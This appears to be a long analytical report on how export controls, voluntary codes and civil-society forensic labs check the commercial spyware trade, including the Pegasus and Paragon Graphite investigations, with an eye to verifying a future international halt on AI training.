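# Civil-society forensic investigations and leaks as a check on spyware restrictions, and what they could reveal about breaches of an AI training halt

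## Rules on spyware that no one inspects

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments to secretly take data from a phone or computer and, in some cases, to control the device. Police forces and intelligence agencies buy it to follow suspects who use encrypted messages. Some have also used it against journalists, opposition politicians and human rights activists. International rules on the trade date from 2013, but they give no official the right to enter a spyware company or a police headquarters and see what the software is doing there. Most of what the public knows about abuse comes from university and NGO laboratories that examine hacked phones, reporters with leaked company files, and plaintiffs in court. Their record is also relevant to any agreement between governments to stop training the most powerful AI systems, because somebody would have to find out who had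 carried on.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to a rule, and anyone with evidence can do it. Inspection is verification by officials who have a right of access to sites, records or people. The international rules on spyware do not provide for inspection, so verification has been left to whoever could do it.

### What the software does and who buys it

A spyware attack has two parts. First, an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a phone's software, gives the attacker access to the device. The spyware itself then copies messages, records calls or tracks the owner's movements. Ron Deibert founded the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that looks for such infections. In The Record's *The Citizen Lab’s director dissects spyware and the ‘proliferating’ market for it*, he says that Pegasus, the best-known spyware, made by the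 Israeli company NSO Group, has hardly evolved as far as he can tell. He considers the exploits the important and expensive part. One that worked on Apple's devices sold for something like $25 million when he spoke, because Apple keeps patching the flaws.

The customers are mainly governments. Police could once tap a line by going to the telephone company, but from the early 2000s officials complained that encrypted messaging had made that route useless, and they looked for ways onto the device itself. Large states can write some of this software for their own agencies. Most states cannot, and even the well-resourced ones buy part of what they use. British intelligence puts the number of countries that have bought such tools at about 100, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

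In *Export Controls and Spyware*, Bromley and Maletta (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 43 spyware makers in 18 states. Israel has eleven, Italy nine and India five, together 58 per cent of the total. The count draws on earlier studies and on company websites and brochures, and they warn that sources on Europe and North America are more plentiful than those on China and Russia. Their figures of two makers in China and one in Russia are therefore probably low.

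### The export control of 2013

The main international rule is an export control from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on lists of arms and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and license exports of them under their own laws. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, it emerged that governments were using surveillance software from Western firms, including the Italian company Hacking Team, against their opponents. Human rights groups campaigned for restrictions, and in 2013 the Wassenaar states added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. Bromley and Maletta would rather call these "single-use" goods, since their makers design them only for police and intelligence agencies.

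The main entry for spyware, item 4.A.5, covers systems, equipment and components "specially designed" for the generation, command and control, or delivery of "intrusion software". Intrusion software means software designed or altered to avoid detection, or to defeat a device's protections, in order to extract or change data or take control. Companion entries cover the related software and technical know-how. The control therefore applies to the vendor's tools for making, sending and directing an infection, not to the code that ends up on the victim's phone.

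Security researchers objected to that wording because people who defend networks also build tools that break into them, for instance in penetration testing, where a client pays someone to attack its systems and find the weak spots. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) traces what followed in the United States. The Commerce Department proposed rules in 2015 and dropped them the same year after widespread objections. American negotiators then returned to Wassenaar and obtained exemptions for reporting software flaws and for responding to cyber incidents. The United States added the amended control to its own regulations only in 2021, eight years after first agreeing to the control. Penetration-testing tools never got an explicit exemption, and some governments appear to license the more advanced ones under the same heading as spyware.

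Suppose an Italian company wants to sell its system to an interior ministry outside the EU. It first has to check whether the product meets the technical description on the list. A tool that does the same job but doesn't meet the description needs no licence, unless the government invokes a "catch-all" control for unlisted goods. If the product does meet the description, the company applies to its national authority for a licence. Under the Wassenaar guidelines, the application should describe the item, including its quantity, value and performance, and identify the applicant, the purchaser, the end-user if different, and the end-use. States can ask for more, and Bromley and Brockmann (2026), in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, suggest requesting the contract and details of any built-in safeguards against misuse.

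The authority then shares the file with other branches of government. National officials say foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and the embassy in the buyer's country are particularly useful. Most states can also refer sensitive cases to a senior political level. EU governments should refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item to commit or facilitate internal repression. In many states, a company that is refused a licence can go to court. The government may then have to show a connection between the software and a human rights violation, which is harder than it would be for rifles.

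All of this happens on paper and before delivery. The officials are judging a forecast of how the buyer will behave.

The Wassenaar states tell each other when they refuse dual-use licences for buyers outside the group, and their licensing officers meet to discuss enforcement. EU governments share approvals as well as refusals among themselves. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not require its members to tell the public anything. Under a 2021 EU regulation, member states must supply licensing data and the European Commission must publish an annual report, though the figures in it are aggregated. Very few states publish their own detailed figures on dual-use licences. Britain and Switzerland are the two notable exceptions, and their data is detailed enough to identify spyware licences. In several countries, journalists have obtained more data through freedom of information requests.

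Licensing has stayed national because the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement designed it that way. Their guidelines leave each decision "under national control", and a change to the control list has no effect in a state until that state writes it into its own law. Korzak notes that the arrangement covers only transfers, not the development, ownership or use of spyware. Under a Wassenaar recommendation, states exporting conventional weapons should consider whether the buyer might use them to violate human rights, but no equivalent recommendation exists for dual-use goods, which include spyware. A member can therefore license spyware to a repressive government without going against anything the group has agreed about human rights.

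Companies can also get round the control. After it came in, FinFisher, the maker of FinSpy spyware, reportedly moved this part of its work to offices in countries outside the arrangement. Other vendors may not need to move if they keep the software on their own servers and give customers a login. Governments disagree about whether anything crosses a border in that case, and so about whether the vendor needs a licence.

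### What the European figures show

The EU publishes more than most. Bromley and Maletta assembled its yearly totals for the intrusion-software entry:

| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 20 (applications) |

These numbers are small and hard to interpret. The 2022 figure counts applications, so the apparent jump from 11 to 20 may not be a rise in licences. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022, and only 14 did for 2023. Some governments also seem to use the entry for penetration-testing tools, so a licence in the table could cover spyware for a secret police force or a test kit for a bank. EU governments refused 13 exports of intrusion-software systems in 2017, nearly as many as the 16 in the table for that year. This suggests that the control can stop some exports, though the totals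 don't include who was refused or why.

For 2022 and 2023 the EU released more licensing data: the number of applications, the destinations, the licences granted and denied, and the member states that granted or denied them. But these categories are not linked, so a reader cannot tell which government licensed what to which country. Sales from one EU state to another are missing because they need no licence. A 2021 reform also gave EU governments a new catch-all control for unlisted surveillance goods, but as of March 2026 Bromley and Brockmann knew of no report that any government or exporter had triggered it.

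### Two codes without penalties

Since 2024 Britain and France have tried a softer, broader approach through their Pall Mall Process, in which states, companies, academics and campaigners write voluntary codes on "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities" (CCICs), which include spyware, exploits, hacking for hire and related services. The first was a Code of Practice for States, which the UK government dates to a meeting in Paris on 3 and 4 April 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025) counts 45 states and international organisations at that meeting. Twenty-seven states now support the code, including the United States, Germany, Italy, Greece, Hungary and Poland. Israel and India, which together have 16 of the 43 spyware makers counted by SIPRI, do not take part in the process.

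Supporters of the code agree to define use as irresponsible if it threatens security, human rights or the stability of cyberspace, lacks appropriate safeguards and oversight, or conflicts with international law. They also commit to weighing the risk of repression when they license exports, and to limiting each export to a specific end-user and a lawful purpose. Many of the commitments are cautiously worded as "exploring opportunities", and the section on exports applies "where applicable and as appropriate".

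Two paragraphs of the Pall Mall Process code directly concern outside researchers. In 11.a.ii, states undertake to look for ways to protect the "independent cyber threat researcher ecosystem, including from intimidatory litigation". In 11.a.iii, they undertake to encourage companies, campaigners and academics to keep studying these tools, including their "technical attributes and effects on human rights". The governments created no inspectors, but they did put on record that they want outsiders to keep investigating. Neither paragraph gives researchers access to licensing files, companies' customer lists or police systems.

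Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs told Panagiotopoulos that drafting the code had started new debates inside governments, and she approves of working with a small group of like-minded states. But she says that without a mechanism for dealing with supporters that ignore it, which it lacks, the code is a "mere declaration of intent". She doubts that governments will volunteer for such a mechanism, since many of them, above all those with poorer armies and intelligence services, regard these tools as important to national security. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur, has a more basic objection. She thinks the process normalizes spyware, because a framework for responsible use implies that use will continue.

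Guidelines for industry followed on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference with representatives from 43 countries. Under the guidelines, companies that develop, sell or finance CCICs should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards and keep systems for monitoring and reporting abuse. They should stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, and should "consider" remedies for victims. A company that does none of this faces no penalty. Pressure would have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export, which have their own interests in the trade.

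Civil society groups had asked for more. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that Access Now, a digital rights organisation, wanted mandatory kill switches that would let a vendor shut off a customer, and stronger rules on transparency and vetting. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are acting at home but that there "isn't really a feedback or reporting mechanism" for either document. Participants spent much of the November meeting on that gap. France and Britain hold quarterly workshops for supporters of the states' code and intend to monitor progress, but supporters do not have to explain a failure to act.

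### Checks after delivery

A single state can still follow up on its own exports. It can require the buyer to sign an end-user certificate that forbids resale or transfer to another agency and limits where and how the buyer may use the item. It can then check whether the buyer has complied, and for conventional arms these checks can include a visit by officials.

Hardly any of this has been applied to spyware. EU governments have a common template for certificates that accompany small arms, but none for CCICs. An official from one government told Bromley and Brockmann that it was thinking of adding language on CCICs to a new form. The two researchers list three follow-up measures that might suit CCICs: watching the media for reports of diversion, gathering such reports through embassies, and obliging the exporter to report cases it suspects or confirms. They give no example of officials visiting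 a buyer to examine a spyware system. Such a visit would be awkward because the buyer is usually another state's police or intelligence service, and the evidence would be a list of the people it is watching.

Two of the three measures depend on outsiders discovering abuse first. An embassy or a licensing office can collect reports of abuse only if a laboratory, a victim or a journalist has produced them. The decision on the next licence also depends on such reports, and national officials stress the value of open-source information when making it. The state system already relies on outsiders, as Bromley and Brockmann's guide shows. They wrote it with money from the British Foreign Office, and several of the cases they cite come from Amnesty International.

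### Misuse, unlicensed export and breach of a code

Spyware rules can be broken in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence. Misuse is the use of spyware against people whom human rights law or the seller's terms protect. Unlicensed export is the transfer of controlled spyware without the licence that national law requires. A state or company breaks a voluntary code when it fails to do what it said it would, though this may be legal.

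Deibert told The Record that a Saudi operator used Pegasus to hack the phone of Ben Hubbard, a *New York Times* reporter who covered the killing of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi. If that attribution is right, the hack is strong evidence of misuse, since it is hard to think of a lawful reason for a foreign government to break into a correspondent's phone. But it is no evidence that the spyware was exported without a licence. The Israeli authorities may have licensed the sale, and nothing on Hubbard's phone could show whether they did.

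A missing licence would not have breached Wassenaar either, because Israel is not a member. Israel applies the Wassenaar dual-use list through its own legislation, and Korzak describes its controls on intrusion software as less stringent than those the members agreed in 2013. An Israeli company that exported without permission would be breaking Israeli law, and Israel would decide how to respond. The hacking took place years before the Pall Mall code existed, and neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia supports the code.

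Public statements can fail to settle whether a spyware company has export licences. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, the investment firm then behind NSO Group, claimed that NSO had received export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it. In another case, the Greek government admitted that it had licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Bromley and Maletta cite this approval among the licensing decisions that NGOs and parliamentarians have criticised.

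The evidence of misuse is mostly on victims' devices, which outsiders can examine with the owner's consent. Ministries and companies hold the evidence of an unlicensed export, and it comes out, if at all, through leaks, lawsuits or official inquiries. Breaches of the voluntary codes may be the hardest to show, because the codes are loosely worded and their supporters do not have to report what they have done.

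### The investigators

Four organisations do much of the outside investigation of hacked phones. The Citizen Lab, which Deibert still directs, examines the devices of people who volunteer for its studies and scans the internet for the servers that spyware companies use. Amnesty International's Security Lab does similar forensic work and publishes technical studies of spyware products, including Intellexa's. Access Now helps activists and journalists who suspect an attack, and in 2023 it published evidence of Pegasus infections in Armenia during its war with Azerbaijan. The SHARE Foundation, a smaller digital rights group in Belgrade, supports people in Serbia whom the authorities may have targeted. None of the four has any official power, so they can examine a phone only if its owner hands it over.

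Deibert took the idea from arms control. Before founding the lab, he worked at Canada's foreign ministry on whether commercial satellites could help verify treaties, an experience he described to The Record as "very formative". He was struck less by the weapons than by the planet-wide system of sensors that could show whether a government was cheating on any future nuclear test ban. Eight or nine years later, he proposed a similar system for the internet, using technical probes to document what governments and companies were doing. Spyware became part of the work only later.

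Deibert was thinking about how to police a ban that did not yet exist. No international halt on AI training is in force today either, though researchers have drafted an agreement for one. A halt would be an agreed stop on training AI systems above some limit of capability or computation, and it might also cover related research. Computation is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs in a training run.

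## How investigators find spyware on a phone

On 13 November 2024, Apple warned David Yambio that someone had targeted his iPhone with spyware. Yambio lives in Italy and founded Refugees in Libya, a group that campaigns for migrants crossing the Mediterranean and helps victims of abuses in Libya seek justice. The warning did not name the spyware or the attacker. Four months later, researchers could tell him the date of the attack but not which company had made the spyware.

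### From a warning to a published finding

A threat notification is a message from a company such as Apple or WhatsApp telling a user that an attacker has targeted them individually. App makers can notice such attacks because they collect crash reports and other diagnostic data from users' phones. Investigators now depend on these warnings. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) covers Yambio's case and several others from Italy, and the lab acknowledges that most of them would have gone undiscovered if Apple and WhatsApp had not notified the targets.

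Yambio took his warning to Artur Papyan, a digital security expert at Cyber HUB-AM. Others go to Access Now's helpline or Amnesty's Security Lab. The Citizen Lab does not answer requests from the general public, and its university's ethics board must approve its research on volunteers. In Yambio's case, the Citizen Lab supported Papyan while he screened the phone, noticed some anomalies and collected the phone's records.

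Amnesty International's *Strengthening the tools behind consensual forensics investigations* (2026) explains that practitioners call their field "consensual digital forensics" because they work only with the owner's informed consent. An investigator looking for spyware also sees call histories, private messages and browsing records, so a careless one could seriously harm the owner. The laboratory also asks for consent before it shares or publishes what it has found. Yambio let the lab pass his data to Apple. A Serbian student activist allowed it to announce a Pegasus infection but not to give a name or exact dates, according to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026).

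The simplest way to get an iPhone's records is to back it up to a computer. An encrypted backup also includes call and browsing history. A full copy of the file system contains more, but to get one Amnesty had to "jailbreak" the phone, which means bypassing Apple's restrictions, and it could not do this on some phones. Investigators can also generate an archive of system diagnostics on the phone.

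According to Yambio's records, on 13 June 2024 a system process that handles Apple accounts used Apple's cloud storage service in a way that made no sense for a normal iPhone. The lab code-named this trace SMALLPRETZEL and found no known traces of Pegasus, Intellexa's Predator or several other products. Apple then confirmed that the details matched an attack it had already identified and blocked in iOS 18. The lab published the case in March 2025 as an attempted infection with spyware it could not identify.

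Investigators also want the attack code itself, but they seldom get it. Amnesty once recovered a file of about 250 kilobytes that a phone had downloaded during an attack, but it was encrypted. By 2021 Pegasus no longer seemed to survive a restart on iPhones, so an investigator would have to copy its program files from memory before anyone switched the phone off.

When a laboratory captures useful material, other people can build on it. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the Citizen Lab, told a US congressional committee that his lab had shared traces of an NSO exploit with Google's Project Zero, a team that studies software flaws (Scott-Railton, 2022, *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*). The team called it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits it had ever seen. Apple's investigation of an NSO exploit reportedly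 revealed that Pegasus had hit at least nine American officials, whose government had not noticed.

### Reading the records

NSO claimed that Pegasus left no traces. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* describes its Security Lab's method for finding them, which relies mainly on timing. The report was published in July 2021 alongside the Pegasus Project, a joint investigation by 17 news organisations.

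On 11 February 2019, the iPhone of the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi stored a file from a web address that Amnesty linked to Pegasus. Nine seconds later, a settings file was changed, probably to stop crash reports from reaching Apple. Two seconds after that, a process called "bh" was running, and within another half minute a process called "roleaboutd" was running too. In September the phone loaded another page from the same set of servers, and "bh" ran again.

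An odd process name alone would prove little, since a phone runs many processes its owner has never heard of. But "bh" also occurs throughout the attack code that the Citizen Lab recovered in 2016 from an attempt to hack the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates. This gave Amnesty a link to NSO that did not depend on the web addresses.

Amnesty then looked for processes that kept appearing just after "bh", or just after a phone had contacted a suspicious iMessage account. It searched for the same names on other people's phones, and its list grew to dozens. Many of the names are near copies of real ones. Pegasus used "launchafd", for instance, where Apple's system has "launchd". Each new name helps to identify others, so an early mistake could lead to more. Amnesty therefore checked whether two of the first suspicious processes shared their names with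 legitimate Apple programs, and found no such programs in recent versions of Apple's system.

The records differ in what they can show, and several have become less useful over time:

| Record | What investigators look for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-usage databases | Suspicious processes and the dates they ran | Omit any process that did not use the network |
| Browser history and saved site icons | Pages on known spyware servers | Safari's history often lasts only a few months |
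| Text messages and attachments | Malicious links or strange files | Newer attacks may need no link |
| Apple account lookups | Contact with an attacker's iMessage account | File empty or missing since iOS 14.7 |
| Crash reports and diagnostics | Apps failing during an attack | Pegasus tried to turn off crash reporting |
| Shutdown log | Processes still running as the phone turned off | Newer Pegasus and Predator versions leave no trace there |

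Crashes can be evidence of an attack because an exploit often makes the app it targets fail. On 23 June 2021, an iPhone belonging to Carine Kanimba, whose father was in prison in Rwanda, received 46 iMessage notifications in one minute. The processes that handle messages crashed and restarted, then crashed again five minutes later. The attack succeeded shortly afterwards.

Pegasus also deleted some of its traces, but this gave investigators another way to find it. An iPhone's data-usage database lists process names in one table and the amount of data each process used in another. Pegasus deleted names from the first table but left the matching entries in the second, so some records of data use had no process name. Amnesty never saw this mismatch on a clean iPhone.

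Apple can also erase evidence unintentionally. When someone turns off an iPhone, the system logs any processes that are slow to stop. Old versions of Pegasus and Predator left traces in this log. In September 2025, iOS 26 began overwriting the log at each shutdown instead of adding to it, which erased the history on phones that had installed the update. Frielingsdorf (2026) reports in *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log* that Apple restored the old behaviour in iOS 26.2. He works for iVerify, which sells a rival way of detecting spyware and wants Apple to give security companies more access, but his complaint that so much depends on one manufacturer's decisions is reasonable.

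Amnesty released its software, the Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT), along with its method. MVT decrypts a backup, reads the relevant files and arranges the events in a single timeline. The user can also give it a list of "indicators of compromise", which are details from earlier attacks such as web addresses, email accounts and process names. According to its documentation, MVT compares, for example, process names with the data-usage records, links with the text messages and file paths with the shutdown log. It saves any matches in separate files for an analyst to examine.

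The lists can change. In September 2022, Amnesty restored a process name it had temporarily removed from its report. In 2026 an outside reviewer, 0xche, assessed MVT and its companion AndroidQF, which collects data from Android phones. 0xche found that they remained the field's standard open-source tools but recommended improvements in security, ease of use and evidence handling.

Before the Pegasus Project appeared, Amnesty and its partner Forbidden Stories, a journalism organisation, asked the Citizen Lab to check Amnesty's method. The lab received backups of several phones and a description of the method, but no information about the owners. It confirmed Pegasus infections in four backups. The lab had also compiled its own list of suspicious processes, which included 28 of the 45 names on Amnesty's list. Citizen Lab's *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International’s Forensic Methods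 for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) adds that the lab had never seen any of the 45 linked to a legitimate app.

This is good evidence that the method finds real infections, but weaker evidence that it avoids false alarms, because the lab did not report a test on a large set of phones known to be clean. The two groups were also not fully independent, since they had exchanged lists of Pegasus web addresses in 2020. But they had built their lists of process names separately, and an overlap of 28 names would be hard to explain if either group had merely collected the names of unusual but harmless processes.

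### From a trace to a product, and from a product to a government

Attribution means linking the trace to a product, then linking the product to the government that used it. Investigators can often complete the first step with technical evidence alone, such as a process name that matches captured code or contact between the phone and a server that belongs to a known spyware system. Sometimes a company with its own data, such as WhatsApp, reaches the same conclusion.

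Naming the government is harder because many governments use the same product. Two Hungarian journalists, András Szabó and Szabolcs Panyi, had traces of the same two attacker accounts on their iPhones. Amnesty takes such overlaps as a possible sign of a single operator. But the account names are invented, so they don't identify that operator. Investigators have to ask who would want to watch these particular people, where the operator's servers are, and which governments have bought the product. The answer may be convincing, but it is inferred from motive and opportunity, and another agency in the same country could have had both.

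The laboratories try to show these differences in their wording. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught*, a June 2025 report on more Italian cases, uses "infected" only for phones where forensic evidence confirms that an attack succeeded. "Targeted" means only that an operator selected the person. "High confidence" is the researchers' judgement of how well the evidence supports a conclusion, with no percentage attached.

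A high-confidence finding can also rest on an earlier one. The lab concluded that Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon Solutions, had infected a European journalist's iPhone because the phone had contacted a server matching a particular fingerprint. The lab had linked that fingerprint to Graphite three months earlier, on what it then called "strong circumstantial evidence", so its conclusion about the phone depends on that link being correct. The link had outside support, because Meta, which owns WhatsApp, had used the lab's work on those servers to help uncover a Paragon attack.

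### Why a clean result proves little

Deibert told The Record that his team can usually time a hack "right down to the second" and then ask the victim whom they were meeting at the time. But a phone may have been hacked even if investigators find no trace of it, because they can check only the records that are left.

Phones delete old logs to make room for new ones, and Android phones keep fewer useful records than iPhones. Amnesty therefore concentrated on iPhones, and most of the Pegasus infections it confirmed were on them. It cautioned that this did not mean Android phones were safer.

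Infections can also be short. Scott-Railton believes that NSO often sells Pegasus by the number of phones a customer can monitor at once. A government with ten licences can infect one phone briefly, then move the licence to another, reaching hundreds of people in a year. One journalist in El Salvador was infected more than forty times. A phone that was infected only once, two years before the examination, might have no traces left to find.

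The lists of known traces are also incomplete. MVT's *Introduction* warns that public indicators are not enough to show that a device is "clean". The laboratories keep some indicators private, and a spyware company can read the public ones and change its product. MVT's *Check an iOS Sysdiagnose* explains that if a user checks an iPhone's diagnostic archive without installing the forensic modules, the program warns that none were loaded, so that nobody mistakes the empty result for a clean one.

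Graphite is even harder to find. Most phone spyware runs as its own process, which can leave marks in the system's records. Graphite loads itself into apps already on the phone, so an analyst may need to know how each app normally works to see that something is wrong. The risk for Paragon, Graphite's maker, is that the makers of those apps may notice, as WhatsApp did.

### Paragon in Italy

Paragon presented itself as more respectable than other spyware companies. An executive told *Forbes* in 2021 that the company would never sell to authoritarian governments. Its contracts forbid customers from using its spyware, Graphite, against journalists or political activists, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Italian hacking scandal exposes the myth of ‘ethical spyware’*.

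In 2024 the Citizen Lab followed up a tip about a single web address and mapped a network of servers that it attributed to Paragon. The lab gave the details to Meta, which later called them pivotal to its investigation. Meta's WhatsApp discovered and blocked a zero-click attack, which could infect a phone without the user touching anything. On 31 January 2025 WhatsApp notified roughly 90 account holders that Paragon's spyware had targeted them.

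Three of the Italians who received the warning let the Citizen Lab examine their Android phones. Luca Casarini and Beppe Caccia founded Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea and criticises the government of Giorgia Meloni. Francesco Cancellato edits Fanpage.it, a news site that had reported on links between extremists and Meloni's party.

The lab looked for a trace it called BIGPRETZEL, which it believes only Graphite leaves. WhatsApp agreed that the trace was associated with Paragon. Caccia's phone had the trace on seven dates between 22 December 2024 and 31 January 2025, the day the warnings went out, and the spyware had also got into two other apps. Casarini's phone had the trace on one date, 23 December. The lab found no trace on Cancellato's phone, but noted that the relevant logs might never have existed or might since have disappeared. It still counted him as a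 target because WhatsApp had warned him.

The lab's June summary table assigns the seven dates to Casarini and the single date to Caccia, the reverse of its March report. The discrepancy doesn't affect the finding that Graphite was on both phones, but anyone matching the infections to the two men's activities would need to know which version is right.

On 29 April 2025, Apple warned another group of iPhone users, including Ciro Pellegrino, head of Fanpage.it's Naples newsroom, and a prominent European journalist who has stayed anonymous. The anonymous journalist's phone had communicated with a Graphite server in January and early February. Its logs from around the same time contained an iMessage account that the lab called ATTACKER1, which also appeared on Pellegrino's phone. Each spyware customer normally has its own infrastructure, so the lab concluded that a single customer, which it did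 not identify, had targeted both journalists. Apple confirmed that it had fixed the vulnerability used in the attacks in iOS 18.3.1.

| Person | Warning | Evidence on the phone | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beppe Caccia | WhatsApp | Graphite infection | Italian government, according to parliament's inquiry |
| Luca Casarini | WhatsApp | Graphite infection | Italian government, according to parliament's inquiry |
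| Francesco Cancellato | WhatsApp | None found | Unknown; inquiry cleared the intelligence services |
| Ciro Pellegrino | Apple | ATTACKER1 account | Unknown |
| Anonymous European journalist | Apple | Graphite infection and ATTACKER1 account | Unknown, but the same customer as for Pellegrino |
| David Yambio | Apple | Attempted infection, product unidentified | Italian intelligence had him under surveillance; link to this attack not established |

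The Italian government changed its account several times. On 6 February 2025 it denied knowing anything about the affair. *The Guardian* reported that night that Paragon had cut off two Italian customers after receiving unsatisfactory answers. Six days later a minister told parliament that Italy was a customer and that its systems were still running. On 14 February the government announced that it and Paragon had jointly suspended them. By 19 February it was refusing to answer further questions from parliament, saying that anything not yet public was classified.

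COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, acknowledged in findings published on 5 June that the government had used Graphite against Casarini and Caccia. The laboratory's evidence had pointed to the product, and COPASIR, which had access to secret material, identified the government as its user. *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that COPASIR also judged the surveillance of the two men and Yambio to be lawful. All three dispute the reasons given. The evidence from the phones could not settle whether the surveillance was lawful, because that depends on who authorised it and why.

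The committee's report concluded that the Italian intelligence services had not used Graphite against Cancellato, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. It could not determine who had. Paragon then disclosed that it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against him. The Record's *Spyware maker cuts ties with Italy after government refused audit into hack* reports that the authorities declined, and that Paragon gave this as its reason for ending its Italian contracts. Italy's intelligence coordinators replied that letting Paragon look would have exposed their operations and damaged their standing with other countries' services. They also denied that Paragon had ended the contracts on its own. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee, said it had queried Paragon's databases directly, which it considered just as good.

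The dispute is about who can read the logs. Press reports say that detailed records of Graphite's use are stored on the customer's premises. COPASIR reported that Paragon does not know whom its customers target. More than a year later, the magazine *WIRED* reported that Paragon has "no technical way to know if customers misuse its software" and no way to disable a customer who does. Runa Sandvik, a security specialist who works with journalists, quotes the article in her newsletter (*About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London*, 2026). She notes Paragon's response that the system becomes ineffective within about 12 hours if it stops receiving updates. She is not reassured, because Russia used a different company's phone-hacking tool after that company had cancelled the contract.

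Paragon may be unable to see its customers' operations from Israel but still able to investigate by reading the logs if a customer lets it in. In that case, Paragon cannot enforce its ban on spying on journalists without the help of the customer it suspects. COPASIR did get access to the databases and could answer questions that no examination of a phone could, but outsiders have to take its word for what the databases contained.

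Italian prosecutors have made little more progress. Violante (2026) reports in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that by June 2026 they had been investigating for over a year and Paragon had not answered the requests they sent through Israel. Meanwhile, the number of cases has grown. The Citizen Lab describes Francesco Nicodemo, a communications executive and political adviser, as the fifth confirmed target in Italy. In November 2026, forensic analysts found advanced spyware on the phone of Giorgia Linardi, a spokesperson for the rescue organisation Sea-Watch. Biselli (2026) reports in *Der Angriff auf uns ist Teil eines Angriffs auf die Demokratie* that it is apparently a different product from those previously found on sea rescuers' phones, and that Sea-Watch is filing a criminal complaint.

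### The argument over the Catalan cases

In Italy, the government eventually confirmed part of the Citizen Lab's findings. A longer dispute over reliability began in Spain in April 2022, when the lab published a report called *CatalanGate*. It identified at least 65 people connected with Catalonia who had been targeted with Pegasus or with spyware from another Israeli company, Candiru. The lab had forensic evidence of infection for 51 of them. That July, Scott-Railton, one of the report's authors, told Congress that the cases included Catalan members of the European Parliament.

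Critics in Spain, including the political scientist José Javier Olivas Osuna, attacked the way the researchers had gathered their cases. The lab had worked with Catalan civil society groups to find possible victims. A search that runs through the independence movement will mostly find victims there, and it cannot show how often Pegasus was used against other Spaniards. The critics also complained that the lab had not published enough data for outsiders to repeat the analysis, or shown how often its methods produced false alarms.

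The objection to the sampling is a good reason not to use the 65 cases to estimate how common spyware was in Spain, or to compare supporters of independence with everyone else. But how a person came to the laboratory doesn't affect what is in their phone's logs. If the traces are genuine, the phone was infected, even if a friend in the same party suggested the test.

Laboratories have good reasons not to publish all their evidence. A phone backup contains years of private correspondence, often with people who never agreed to an examination, and a full list of indicators would show spyware makers what to erase. But this secrecy leaves readers relying on the laboratory's judgement. A second laboratory can examine the evidence without making it public. Amnesty's Security Lab examined a sample of the Catalan cases and independently confirmed traces of Pegasus. Because it covered only a sample,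 this check supports the method more strongly than it supports each of the 51 findings. It also doesn't establish the rate of false alarms, which would require testing many phones that both sides accept as clean.

The Spanish state also provided partial confirmation. According to Spanish press reports, Paz Esteban, then head of the national intelligence service, told a closed parliamentary committee in May 2022 that her agency had spied on 18 of the people concerned, with a judge's approval. This makes it hard to dismiss the whole affair as a laboratory error, but most of the 65 cases still have no official explanation. Spanish victims told Rijtano that when they ask for even basic information, the authorities still cite national security.

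## How investigators trace operators, servers and suppliers

Investigators can examine a phone only if someone suspects an attack and hands over the device. They can also start with the servers that send spyware its commands and receive the stolen messages, because these are on the public internet. Or they can start with the companies that make and sell the spyware, which need directors, owners and registered offices.

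### Recognising a spyware server

A Pegasus customer needs some servers to deliver the infection and others, called command-and-control servers, to direct infected phones and collect their data. Citizen Lab's *Hide and Seek* (2018) reports that NSO or the customer usually rents the servers that phones contact, and that these appear to pass the traffic through a chain of other machines to the customer's own premises. Phones anywhere must be able to reach the rented servers, so researchers can reach them too.

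Investigators can identify spyware servers by how they respond to visitors, because a server's response depends on the software it runs. In 2016, Pegasus servers showed unwanted visitors a "decoy page" that looked like part of an ordinary website, but the code that produced it probably existed only on spyware servers. A researcher who had seen one of these pages could record its distinctive features as a "fingerprint", then search the internet for other servers that gave the same response.

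The lab first found Pegasus servers through a mistake by hackers in the United Arab Emirates whom it was already tracking. They used one email address to register two websites. One was connected with a different spyware product, and the other had a Pegasus link on its homepage. In August 2016 the lab opened the link that Ahmed Mansoor had received, captured the spyware and fingerprinted its servers. It found 237 matching machines. NSO had apparently shut down nearly all of them at least two days before the lab published anything.

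NSO then removed the decoy pages and set its servers to close any connection that did not request a valid address. FinFisher and Hacking Team had made similar changes after the lab exposed them. But one Pegasus customer accidentally reused some old equipment, which helped the lab find the new servers. To match the lab's new fingerprints, a machine had to both set up encrypted connections and forward traffic in particular ways.

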